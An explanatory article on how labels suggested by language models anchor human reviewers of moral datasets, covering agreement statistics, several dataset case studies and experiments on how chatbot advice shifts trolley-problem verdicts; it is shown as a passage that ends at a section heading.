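# How model-suggested labels anchor human moral annotators

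## What a human-verified moral label is

A human-verified moral label is a judgment on a moral question that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) wrote and a person then reviewed. Researchers collect thousands of these labels to train models in moral judgment and to score the judgments that models make. A label may give a verdict (such as "wrong" or "acceptable"), name a value at stake (such as honesty), or place an act on a numerical scale. It often comes with a rationale, which gives the reasons for the label.

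Reviewing a label usually takes less time than producing one from scratch, and the term "human-verified" reassures people who use the data. But the term doesn't specify what the reviewers saw before deciding. This matters because people's judgments can shift towards an answer they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the broad sense that matters for data, anchoring is any shift towards a suggested label, whatever mental process causes it.

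### One item, three routes

People disagree, for example, about whether it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings. In an older Pew Research Center survey, 43% of Americans said that lying is morally wrong even when it spares someone's feelings. BIV's *How Canadians lie and how we justify telling untruths* (2023) reports that 55% of Canadians find such a lie permissible. The polls asked different questions in different countries, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but each found large groups on both sides.

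A dataset builder can get a label for this item by asking annotators to read it and choose an answer without seeing a suggested label. If a hundred annotators resemble the Canadian sample, about 55 will answer "acceptable". For simplicity, we'll assume the other 45 answer "wrong".

In a second route, the builder first sends the item to the model and gets back a suggested label, such as "acceptable", perhaps with a rationale. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same item to illustrate what a model can supply: honesty counts against the lie, the friend's well-being counts in its favour, and a sentence explains why someone who values honesty might tell the truth anyway. In this practice, called pre-annotation, the annotator sees the item and the suggestion together, and either leaves the label or changes it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues,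 2025) notes that pre-annotation can cut weeks of annotation to days, but that reviewers may leave a wrong suggestion in place (undercorrection) or change a right one (overcorrection).

In the third route, the annotator answers alone before seeing the model's answer, and may then revise. The builder gets two answers from the same person, one from before the suggestion and one from after.

All three routes can produce a row of data labeled "acceptable" that a person has approved. Someone who downloads only the final labels cannot tell which route produced them.

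### Dependent and independent verification

Survey researchers met this problem well before language models existed, when one worker checked another's coding of interview answers. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two ways of checking. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first result and looks for errors in it. In independent verification, the checker repeats the work without seeing the first result, and the two results are then compared. Dependent verification tends to catch only a fraction of the errors, but independent verification costs more, takes more organising, and introduces errors of its own.

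Pre-annotation is dependent verification. Unaided labelling becomes independent verification once the builder compares the human labels with the model's. The answer-first route starts as independent verification and becomes dependent when the annotator sees the model's answer.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give an idea of how much extra human work independent judgment requires. In their design, a person and an AI system judge the same case separately, and a second person decides if their answers differ. Across ten datasets, which range from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting faked videos, between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person. All of those tasks had a correct answer. Contested moral items might need a second person even more often, and it is less clear what breaking the tie would achieve.

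### Acceptance rate and uptake

The acceptance rate, the share of suggested labels that reviewers leave unchanged, is the easiest figure to compute from reviewed data. It differs from uptake, which is the share of judgments that follow the suggestion because people saw it.

In a hypothetical example, a hundred annotators review the suggested label "acceptable" for the white lie and 85 keep it, an acceptance rate of 85%. If 55 of the hundred would have chosen "acceptable" without the suggestion, it moved a net 30 people. If 83 would have, it moved a net two. The reviewed data look identical in both cases, so to estimate uptake, a researcher has to vary what annotators see. For instance, the researcher could show a random half of them the item with no suggestion, or with the opposite one, and compare the groups. This comparison gives only a net figure, because a few people may move away from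 a suggestion they distrust and offset some of the movement towards it.

Research on how people use AI advice has a similar pair of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies and found that researchers often report an agreement fraction together with a switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the number of decisions that match the system's, divided by all decisions. It defines the switch fraction as the number of decisions people changed to agree with the system, divided by the number in which they initially disagreed with it.

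On the answer-first route, suppose 55 annotators say "acceptable", 45 say "wrong", and nine of the 45 switch after seeing the model's "acceptable". The agreement fraction is 64/100, or 0.64, and the switch fraction is 9/45, or 0.20. The 55 who agreed from the start raise the agreement fraction, though their agreement shows no influence from the model, which is why *Knowing About Knowing* restricts its measure of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement.

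The acceptance rate is closely related to the agreement fraction. The switch fraction is closer to uptake, but the two can still differ. A person who has already answered "wrong" may defend that answer, even though the same person might have accepted the suggestion if they had seen it before answering. This matters because 20 of the 22 studies in the review had people answer first, and only four showed the advice from the outset (some did both). Pre-annotation shows the advice from the outset, so much of what researchers know about reliance on AI comes from people who saw the advice at a different point than label reviewers do.

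### Majority vote, agreement and F1

Builders often reduce several people's answers to one reference label, usually by majority vote, and that label then counts as correct when someone trains or scores a model. If two of three annotators call a white lie acceptable and one calls it wrong, the reference label is "acceptable", just as if all three had agreed. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) applied majority vote to 500 moral items with three annotators each. They left out items without a usable majority, and they treat the result as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

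Builders also report inter-annotator agreement, as evidence that the labels do not hang on who happened to do the work. The raw share of matching answers flatters everyone, because people match by luck too. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* illustrates this with coins: two observers who each toss a fair coin to choose between two categories will agree half the time. Kappa statistics take out that luck:

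kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators match on 80 of 100 items. If each uses "wrong" and "acceptable" equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If each calls 90% of the items acceptable, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa is for more. Machidon and colleagues' human annotators had a raw agreement of 0.881 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755.

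Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreements instead of matches. It works with any number of annotators, with missing answers and with ordered scales, where a small disagreement should count for less than a large one. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, give an example in which five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha is 0.76 if the calculation takes the order of the points into account, and 0.48 if every mismatch counts the same. Researchers face the same choice when annotators rate actions on a scale from "very wrong" to "fine".

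Hayes and Krippendorff require any agreement statistic to come from observers who work independently of each other. Annotators who have all seen the same suggested label hardly meet this condition, and Beck and colleagues warn that their agreement may overstate quality.

The F1 score measures how well a model's labels match a set of reference labels. Suppose the reference labels mark 20 of 100 acts as wrong. A model marks 25 as wrong, and 15 of those are among the 20. Its precision, the share of its "wrong" labels that match the reference, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the reference's "wrong" items that it finds, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. Accuracy can mislead here because a model that never called anything wrong would match 80 of the 100 labels, yet its F1 for "wrong" would be zero. "Correct" here means only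 "the same as the reference label", so if a model's suggestion influenced the reference label, it also influences the score.

### Why moral items have no answer key

Beck and colleagues had annotators extract carbon dioxide figures from company reports. If a reviewer accepts a wrong figure, anyone can confirm the mistake by opening the report, so undercorrection is clearly defined. The white lie has no equivalent source to check, and, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes, personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. Even someone who is sure that moral truths exist can check a verdict on the white lie only by making another moral judgment, and human moral judgments are what the dataset was meant to supply.

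In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), three annotators labelled the same 100 everyday dilemmas. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.92 on which option would benefit the person in the story, but 0.71 on whether that person plays a good, bad or neutral role, which calls for a moral appraisal. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the drop, since the same people read the same texts.

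*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates annotation error, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from legitimate disagreement, which it calls human label variation. It cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences between model answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. Preferences are not moral verdicts, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement followed stable tendencies of particular annotators rather than scattering at random around one true label.

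Xu and colleagues go further and argue that datasets should preserve such variation for its own sake. They acknowledge that somebody often has to decide, but point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and still record dissenting opinions.

If a dataset should capture the spread of answers, a suggested label can damage the data even when no reviewer makes a mistake. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) keeps every individual judgment and gives each dilemma a consensus score, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity. The white lie, at 55 to 45, would score 0.55. If reviewers who see the suggested label "acceptable" end up at 85 to 15, the score rises to 0.85, and the dataset records a consensus that the annotators did not have without the suggestion.

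Annotators also disagree about the reasons for their verdicts. When Machidon and colleagues' annotators judged an everyday act wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles to explain why. The overlap between annotators, calculated as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose, averaged 0.42. For example, if one annotator chose harm and truthfulness and another chose only truthfulness, their overlap would be 0.5. A model's rationale could therefore change the reasons an annotator records without changing the verdict, and an acceptance rate for verdicts would not measure that change.

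Not every moral label is a matter of taste. Annotators do misread stories, and nearly everyone agrees on some acts, which leaves a suggestion little room to change anyone's answer. But most measures of good and bad reliance can't be used on contested items such as the white lie, because they sort cases by whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer were right, and nobody can determine that for these items. Uptake can still be measured because it compares people's answers with other people's answers, which doesn't require knowing the right one.

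For moral data, the natural standard is the label the reviewer would have chosen without seeing the model's suggestion. A reviewer who leaves "acceptable" in place may have thought so already, may have had no view until the model offered one, or may have disagreed too mildly to change it. The acceptance rate counts all three cases the same way, so it doesn't show how often reviewers would have chosen the same label on their own.

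## How moral datasets put a model's answer before reviewers

Two moral datasets from 2023, FULCRA and ValuePrism, took most or all of their labels from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Models have improved a lot since, so neither dataset shows how well today's models judge moral questions. But dataset builders still validate labels as these two projects did, by reporting that reviewers agreed with each other and rarely objected. How strongly either fact supports the labels depends on what the reviewers saw and how they could respond.

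### People revise the uncertain labels

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) labels the values behind chatbots' answers. It uses Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which sorts human motives into ten broad values, such as security, benevolence and achievement, and divides these into 58 narrower items. An answer gets +1 on an item it aligns with, −1 on an item it opposes, and 0 if there is no obvious connection. The dataset has 5,000 answers to 2,500 questions, most of which testers wrote to provoke harmful output. Labelling every answer on all 58 items by hand would take 290,000 decisions.

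One of the questions is how much a hitman costs. A model that warned the user that hiring one is illegal got +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. A model that quoted a price of $200 to $2,500 got −1 for conformity and security, and +1 for achievement. The last label makes sense if achievement includes completing the task the user set, which is how Yao and colleagues interpret it elsewhere. But a person starting with a blank form might never think to give that answer +1 for achievement, while someone who finds the label already filled in only has to decide whether it is defensible.

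GPT-4 labelled every answer five times, each time with a different prompt. One prompt asked for all the relevant items at once, and another split the 58 items into two sets. A third made GPT-4 go through the items one by one, a fourth told it to act as a sociologist and psychologist who knows Schwartz's theory, and a fifth changed the order of the items. The majority vote of the five runs became the label. Yao and colleagues then scored how consistent the runs were, and sent the answers that scored below 0.6 to three people with master's degrees in psychology. (The printed formula measures deviation from the majority, so a high score means low consistency, but the text leaves little doubt that they meant to send the inconsistent answers.) These reviewers saw GPT-4's majority label next to the answer and revised the label where they disagreed. Their combined revisions became the final label.

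Most labels therefore entered the dataset without human revision. Sending people the uncertain cases is a sensible use of their expensive time if the model's mistakes are mostly random, since random mistakes will differ from run to run. It works badly for a bias that GPT-4 shows under all five prompts, because the runs give the same answer and nobody reviews it. If GPT-4 credited every compliant answer with achievement, that bias alone would never send an answer to a reviewer.

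Models trained on the labels can learn the same tendency. Yao and colleagues trained several smaller models to predict the labels, and the best, Llama 2 7B, was 83.2% accurate on the tenth of the dataset they held back for testing. Since GPT-4 wrote most of the labels, this accuracy mainly measures how well the smaller model predicts GPT-4's labels.

### Higher agreement as evidence for the labels

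Yao and colleagues checked the labels in two rounds. In the first, the three reviewers and GPT-4 each labelled 200 items from scratch. In the second, the reviewers revised labels that GPT-4 had written, and they agreed with each other much more than in the first round. They also said that a large part of GPT-4's labels were reasonable and useful as a reference, and they made few revisions where GPT-4 had given the same label under different prompts. Yao and colleagues took this as confirmation that the labels were valid.

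The suggested labels may be good, but higher agreement among reviewers doesn't establish that. Three reviewers who accepted every label they saw would agree perfectly, even if the labels were random. Real reviewers are less passive, but whenever they defer to a shared suggestion, their agreement rises regardless of the suggestion's quality. Anyone who knows how often they defer can calculate the size of this increase.

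Practice may also have helped, because the reviewers had labelled 200 items by hand before they began revising. With 58 items to keep in mind, people working alone will each overlook different ones. A suggestion that reminds all three reviewers of an item they had forgotten raises their agreement and also improves the labels. Deference, practice and useful reminders would each raise agreement in the second round, so we can't tell from higher agreement which of them caused it.

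The pattern of revisions is better evidence. The reviewers revised GPT-4's shaky labels more often than its firm ones, so they were exercising some judgment, assuming that nothing on the screen showed them which labels were shaky.

The first round was independent verification, which Yao and colleagues deserve credit for including. Two runs of GPT-4 with the same prompt matched more than 80% of the time. Runs with different prompts were about as consistent as the human reviewers, or more so, at around 0.65 for the 58 items and 0.72 for the broader values. These figures are good evidence of reliability on a fiddly task, but they compare GPT-4 only with itself and the people only with each other. If GPT-4 always credited compliant answers with achievement and the people never did, both would still be perfectly consistent. Testing validity would require comparing GPT-4's labels on the 200 items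 with labels that people had chosen on their own.

### People rate a sample

To build ValuePrism, the dataset behind *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen and colleagues had people rate GPT-4's output but not correct it. The researchers filtered 31,000 situations from 1.3 million that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier AI system for moral judgment. For each situation, GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties at stake, explained each one in a sentence, and marked its valence (whether it supports the action, opposes it, or could do either). This produced 218,000 entries, about seven per situation.

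Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then rated a tenth of the dataset. They saw the situation, the entries and GPT-4's explanations, and judged whether each entry was relevant and of good quality. All three raters marked 91% of the entries as good and 87% of the valences as correct. These figures count only unanimous judgments, so a majority vote would have given figures at least as high.

However, the raters' question was easy to say yes to. Nearly anyone would rightly agree that honesty is relevant to a white lie, and they would probably say the same of trust, kindness, respect and loyalty. The raters' approval shows that a value belongs on some reasonable list, but not that people would have written this list themselves. Rating the valence is closer to making a moral judgment, and the raters were unanimous slightly less often on that question.

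The 91% also lacks a baseline. Sorensen and colleagues paired situations with values that GPT-4 had listed for other situations, to train their own model to recognise irrelevant values. Including some of these mismatched values in the rating task would have shown how readily the raters approve of anything plausible.

The workers could also add any value, right or duty that GPT-4 had missed, and they did so 0.35% of the time. There may have been little to add. Sorensen and colleagues had found in early trials that GPT-4 lists a wider range of considerations than the average annotator, and the seven entries on the screen already covered the obvious ones. The low rate may also reflect effort, since workers had to think of a new entry and type it in but could finish the task by leaving the box empty. Reading seven considerations may also make it harder to think of an eighth of a different kind.

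Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the lists were less complete than the 0.35% implies. Sorensen and colleagues trained a model called Kaleido on GPT-4's entries, then had annotators compare the two models' lists for 200 new situations. The three largest versions of the Kaleido system beat GPT-4 on coverage, accuracy and overall preference, and annotators preferred the versions that produced longer lists. If GPT-4's lists had lacked something only 0.35% of the time, other lists could rarely have been more complete. People seem able to recognise a missing consideration when another list contains it, though they hardly ever supply one themselves. Annotators may also have preferred the longer lists partly because a longer list looks more thorough, whatever is on it.

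Sorensen and colleagues also wanted to know whose values GPT-4's lists represent. They recruited 613 people, trying especially to reach marginalised groups, and collected 31,000 judgments on 683 entries from 100 situations, or about 45 per entry. Participants marked whether they agreed with each entry and whether a perspective was missing. The researchers found no notable differences between demographic groups.

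This is somewhat reassuring, because a group whose concerns the list badly ignored should have objected more than the others. But every group saw the same list before answering. If seeing an entry makes people more likely to agree with it, it also makes the groups' answers more alike, and this may hide differences that would have appeared had they named the values themselves. Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than showing that the groups are alike.

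### Accepting takes one click

Islam and Goldwasser (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, let reviewers correct the labels as well as judge them. They used tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and labels from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into pairs such as care/harm, fairness/cheating and liberty/oppression. A morality frame combines one of these foundations with the roles that people or things play. For example, in a tweet that calls President Biden's vaccine mandate tyranny, the foundation is oppression, Biden is the "negative actor" who causes the harm, and "we" are the "negative target" who suffer it.

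GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, chose the foundation and the roles and wrote an explanation for each. Nine reviewers then saw the tweet with all of this beneath it and answered only whether the foundation and the roles were correct. Answering "yes" completed the tweet. A reviewer who answered "no", even over a minor objection to one role, had to choose another foundation, highlight the people or things involved, and give each a role.

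Each reviewer judged 150 tweets, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.979. Islam and Goldwasser counted GPT-4o's answer as correct when most reviewers pressed "yes", and they report an accuracy of 90.79%, or 92.67% for the moral foundation alone. The overall accuracy is in effect the share of GPT-4o's answers that most reviewers accepted.

When reviewers saw no explanations, the accuracy fell to 64.81%. If the labels were the same in both conditions, the explanations alone led a majority to accept the label on about a quarter of the tweets, either by clarifying what GPT-4o meant or by persuading reviewers of something they would otherwise have rejected. Islam and Goldwasser say that annotators in the comparison judged without looking at explanations, which suggests that the labels were the same. But in their results table, they name the two conditions after how they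 prompted GPT-4o. The model may have produced worse labels when prompted without explanations, in which case the drop would be weak evidence about the reviewers.

No group labelled the tweets without suggestions, so the study gives no estimate of how much the suggestions influenced the labels. In a survey, five reviewers called the unaided task very hard, three hard, and one okay. With labels and explanations, eight called it easy and one okay. Reviewers also reported that the explanations cut their time by at least half. These are good reasons to use suggestions, but people who find a task very hard alone and easy when shown an answer are presumably relying on the answer. The reviewers were volunteers from the researchers' academic networks, and five worked in language processing and computational social science, so they may have been more careful than crowd workers, or more favourable towards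 the tool.

GPT-4o also did worse on tweets that contain no moral judgment, and tended to find one anyway. One tweet only reported that the Pentagon would require the vaccine for all troops by 15 September. GPT-4o labelled it authority/subversion and explained that the Pentagon was using its authority to protect the troops' health, a motive that isn't in the tweet. If reviewers keep such labels, the debate will look more moralised than it was.

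### Agreement without a suggested label

An alpha of 0.979 is unusually high for moral labels. The best comparison is with *A Holistic Framework for Analyzing the COVID-19 Vaccine Debate*, in which Pacheco, Islam and colleagues (2022) gathered the 750 tweets from which Islam and Goldwasser later drew their 150. Three doctoral students in computer science read eight examples, practised on two more, and then chose each tweet's moral foundation unaided. Their alpha was 0.61, and it rose to 0.79 on the easier question of whether a tweet was for or against the vaccine. The reviewers who saw GPT-4o's answer therefore agreed more about a tweet's moral foundation than these students did about its stance on the vaccine.

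Anchoring may not explain the whole gap between 0.61 and 0.979, because the annotators were different people and the later study used only a fifth of the tweets. Islam and Goldwasser also settled some three-way disagreements by discussion. In one case, GPT-4o had assigned sanctity/degradation to a tweet that compared the "gene jab" to petrol on flames. One reviewer accepted this, another chose care/harm, and a third saw no moral foundation. Islam and Goldwasser don't specify whether they calculated alpha before or after such discussions, or whether it covers the yes-or-no answers or the final labels. Even so, different annotators and a smaller sample seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

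People chose the 2022 labels for the same tweets without seeing a suggestion. Comparing those labels with the reviewed ones would show where the two differ and whether, in those cases, the reviewed labels tend to match GPT-4o's suggestions. Islam and Goldwasser instead scored GPT-4o against the reviewers' votes. The comparison would be particularly useful for the non-moral tweets, where GPT-4o was weakest, because the students had put 304 of the 750 tweets in that category.

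In other moral corpora, agreement tends to be lower still. For the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, 23 trained annotators labelled 35,108 tweets by hand, with three to eight annotators per tweet. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, calculated alpha for each of the corpus's five foundations and found low to moderate agreement throughout, with authority, loyalty and purity noticeably below care and fairness. For *The Pulse of Mood Online* (2024), five annotators discussed their disagreements in two training sessions, then each labelled 850 tweets individually. Their Fleiss' kappa was about 0.30 for moral categories and 0.42 for emotions.

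Much of this disagreement is systematic. Ren and colleagues trained one model to predict labels from the text alone and another that also learned each annotator's habits. Including those habits raised the average F1 score from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100. If annotators all accepted the same suggested label, the data would not show these habits, and the resulting agreement would look like an improvement.

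Some of the low kappas are an artefact, however, because kappa falls when one category is much more common than the other. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) attributes its mostly low kappas partly to the rarity of moral language in the posts, so it also reports a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which fixes chance agreement at one half for two categories. The annotators in the earlier example with a kappa of −0.11 would have a PABAK of 0.6. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) describes the PABAK values of both the Twitter and Reddit corpora as medium.

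Subject matter also affects agreement. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a collection of Chinese social media posts, had high kappas on about half of its topics, perhaps because those topics are explicitly moral. High agreement on moral labels is therefore not a sure sign that annotators relied on a suggestion. Checking for this requires an agreement figure from annotators who labeled the same kind of material without suggestions. The two studies of vaccine tweets come closer to providing one than most pairs of studies do.

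### People label first and models recheck

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual order in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*. Their benchmark, X-Value, consists of 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages on public issues such as migration, religion and gender equality. Two native speakers of the language first label whether the values each answer conveys are appropriate. They may consult a search engine but not a language model. They go through seven checkpoints, which cover faults such as invented facts, one-sided argument and insulting language, and an answer that fails any checkpoint is labelled inappropriate. A third native speaker settles disagreements between the two. None of the three has seen a suggested label at this point.

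Five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, then recheck the answers that people have labelled appropriate. If at least four of the five flag a problem, the answer goes back to the annotators, who review it again with the models' feedback. The models don't recheck answers that people have labelled inappropriate.

Chen and colleagues say they check only one side because public issues often draw on several fields, so annotators may lack the knowledge to notice a problem and may label a flawed answer appropriate. This reasoning is good when an answer invents a law or statistic, because the annotator can look up the claim once a model has flagged it. But other checkpoints cover whether an answer on a contested issue leaves out important perspectives or pushes one view too hard. The annotator can't look that up, and the feedback amounts to a second opinion backed by at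 least four votes.

Rechecking only the labels on one side can shift a dataset even if every change is defensible. Suppose annotators label 50 of 100 answers appropriate and 50 inappropriate, and ten labels in each half could have gone either way. The models flag the ten close calls labelled appropriate, and the annotators change six of them. The split is now 44 to 56, which makes the benchmark stricter. If the models had also flagged the ten close calls labelled inappropriate, and the annotators had changed six of those too, the split would have stayed at 50 to 50.

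The finished benchmark does lean towards "inappropriate". Chen and colleagues wanted a balanced mix, and they selected answers with the help of preliminary verdicts from three models. They don't state the final split in their main results, but their accuracy figures reveal it. Using a short prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched 92.33% of the "appropriate" labels, 57.52% of the "inappropriate" ones, and 69.78% overall. If p is the share of appropriate answers, then

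0.9233p + 0.5752(1 − p) = 0.6978

which gives p ≈ 0.35. About 65% of the answers thus carry the label "inappropriate". The recheck can only have pushed in that direction, but so did the rule that one failed checkpoint is enough. Separating the two would take a count of the labels that changed after the recheck.

How much of the dataset the recheck sends back also depends on which models do it. Two of the five, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the ten models that Chen and colleagues later tested on the finished benchmark. When working through the checkpoints, GPT-5.2 rejected 63% of the answers with a final label of "appropriate", while Gemini 3 Flash rejected only 11%. Requiring four votes keeps one very strict model from sending back most of the dataset. But wherever a flag from either of these two models helped change a label, the benchmark now scores that model against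 a label it influenced.

The test of annotators' work is also one-sided. Each set of 50 answers includes ten that the three preliminary models unanimously judged inappropriate, and Chen and colleagues consider a language's annotation satisfactory if the annotators label more than 95% of these the same way. A language with all seven issue categories has 70 such answers, so an annotator can disagree with the models on at most three and would fail for disagreeing on four, even after careful thought. Labelling every answer inappropriate would pass. The models' verdicts can therefore affect the labels even if annotators never see them, because they help determine whose work is good enough to keep.

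## Experiments on AI advice and moral judgment

None of the dataset builders above compared people who saw one suggested label with similar people who saw the opposite one, so their figures don't measure how far a suggestion moves a moral judgment. Psychologists have made this comparison, mostly by giving people a chatbot's advice on a dilemma and then asking for a verdict. Because the advice comes before the verdict, it is effectively a suggested label.

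Many of these experiments use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch version, a person can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

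### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) first asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked several times in slightly different words, two weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some answers were for the sacrifice and others against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

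A week later, they recruited 1,851 US residents online. Each participant read one of the two dilemmas and one of the six answers, then judged what was right. Some transcripts named ChatGPT as the source, and the rest credited the same words to "a moral advisor". They assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand, and a difference in their verdicts can be attributed to the advice.

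In the footbridge dilemma, when the transcript named ChatGPT as the source of the advice, 63% of participants approved of the push after reading advice in favour of it, and 25% after reading advice against it. When it named the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%, so the advice changed which side had the majority in both cases. The advice also shifted verdicts on the switch dilemma with either source, but the effect there seems to have been weaker.

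Krügel and colleagues conclude that naming ChatGPT as the source hardly reduced the influence of the advice. Their footbridge figures leave some room for doubt. The gap between the two groups was 38 percentage points for ChatGPT and 55 for the moral advisor, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot may have offered a little protection.

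### Why people's reports of independence were mistaken

After participants gave their verdicts, Krügel and colleagues asked whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. Many may really have been unaffected by the advice, so the evidence that some were wrong comes from comparing the groups, not from this figure.

Because there were only two possible verdicts, a participant who replied yes was in effect claiming that they would have given the same verdict without advice, and one who replied no that they would have given the opposite verdict. Suppose 45% of people would approve of the push without advice. If participants could tell how the advice had affected them, about 45% would report that they would have approved without it, whichever advice they had read.

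But participants who had read advice in favour of the sacrifice were still more likely to say they would have approved of it without the advice. This difference was significant in both dilemmas and for both sources. It was significantly smaller than the difference in actual verdicts only when the moral advisor gave the advice in the footbridge dilemma. Some participants must have mistaken a view that came from the advice for their own. The comparison can't show which participants did so, because it compares whole groups.

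Participants were more willing to suspect that the advice had influenced the others. Only 67% thought the others would have made the same judgment without it, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

The survey can't distinguish people who didn't notice the influence from people who noticed it and preferred not to admit it. Either way, asking reviewers whether the suggested labels swayed them is a poor way for a dataset builder to find out.

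### Advice with and without an argument

ChatGPT's answers contained reasons as well as a recommendation, so participants might have been responding to good arguments. To test this, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran a second experiment in May 2023 and analysed responses from 1,269 participants in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). They used only the footbridge dilemma and varied three things in a 2 × 2 × 2 design: whether the advice was for or against the push, whether it included an argument, and whether it came from ChatGPT or a moral advisor. For the versions without an argument, they took two of the original ChatGPT answers and cut everything but the recommendation.

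| Experiment and source of the advice | Approved the push when advised to | Approved the push when advised not to | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| First experiment, moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Follow-up, moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
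| Follow-up, moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 |

Removing the argument made no significant difference for either source, and the gaps were, if anything, slightly wider without it. A verdict alone was enough to influence judgments, which matters because many annotation tools show a label with no rationale.

The result seems to conflict with Islam and Goldwasser's finding that reviewers accepted far more of GPT-4o's labels when the labels came with explanations. But an explanation can help people understand a label without making the verdict more persuasive. A label such as "authority/subversion" on a tweet may make little sense until someone explains it, whereas a recommendation to push the stranger is already clear.

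The follow-up is limited to a single dilemma and to advice from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues point out that by the time of the experiment, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and no longer took sides. This change hardly affects a test of how people respond to a given text, but today's models may write more persuasive advice.

Like the first experiment, the follow-up had no group that judged without advice. The difference between 70% and 27% approval shows that advice mattered, but not how many people each recommendation moved. If 27% would have approved without advice, only the advice to push had an effect, but if 50% would have approved, both recommendations did.

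A more serious problem is that both experiments excluded participants who couldn't correctly identify both their advisor and the advice at the end. In the first experiment, only 767 of the 1,851 participants passed. Krügel and colleagues chose this rule, which they had preregistered, because they wanted to study people who knew what the advice was and where it came from. But people who skim the advice are probably less influenced by it, so excluding them makes the average effect larger. Some participants who resisted the advice may also have been excluded because they misremembered it as agreeing with them.

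If, pessimistically, the advice had no effect on the people excluded, and the same share of every group was excluded, the first experiment's 38-point gap for ChatGPT would shrink to about 16 points in the full sample (38 × 767/1,851). That would still be a substantial effect.

### A null result on the footbridge

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added the missing comparison with people who received no advice. In a first survey, 111 Japanese adults judged both dilemmas unaided, and 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% of the push. In a second survey, 1,814 other people each received advice on one of four tasks, two of which were the trolley dilemmas. GPT-4 wrote all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from an expert.

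The advice moved verdicts in both directions on the switch dilemma, whichever source participants believed it came from, but had no significant effect on the footbridge dilemma. Each group had over 100 people, so a gap like the one between 63% and 25% would have been easy to detect. Any effect on the footbridge dilemma was therefore much smaller than in the American experiments.

The group without advice is not an ideal baseline, because it came from an earlier survey and its members answered several tasks in a row. But this can't explain the footbridge result, since people who read advice for the push also gave similar answers to those who read advice against it.

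Ikeda suggests that reasoned advice may not influence judgments driven by strong negative emotion, and that Japanese participants may be particularly resistant to it. The low share who approved of the push without advice is a less likely explanation. In another task, participants needed urgent surgery and had to choose between a male surgeon with 20 years' experience and a female surgeon with 30. Without advice, a similar share (21.6%) chose the man, and advice in his favour raised it.

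Another possible reason is that Ikeda analysed everyone who responded, including people who may have barely read the advice. That can't be the full explanation either, because the advice still showed an effect on the switch dilemma.

### Smaller shifts in everyday dilemmas

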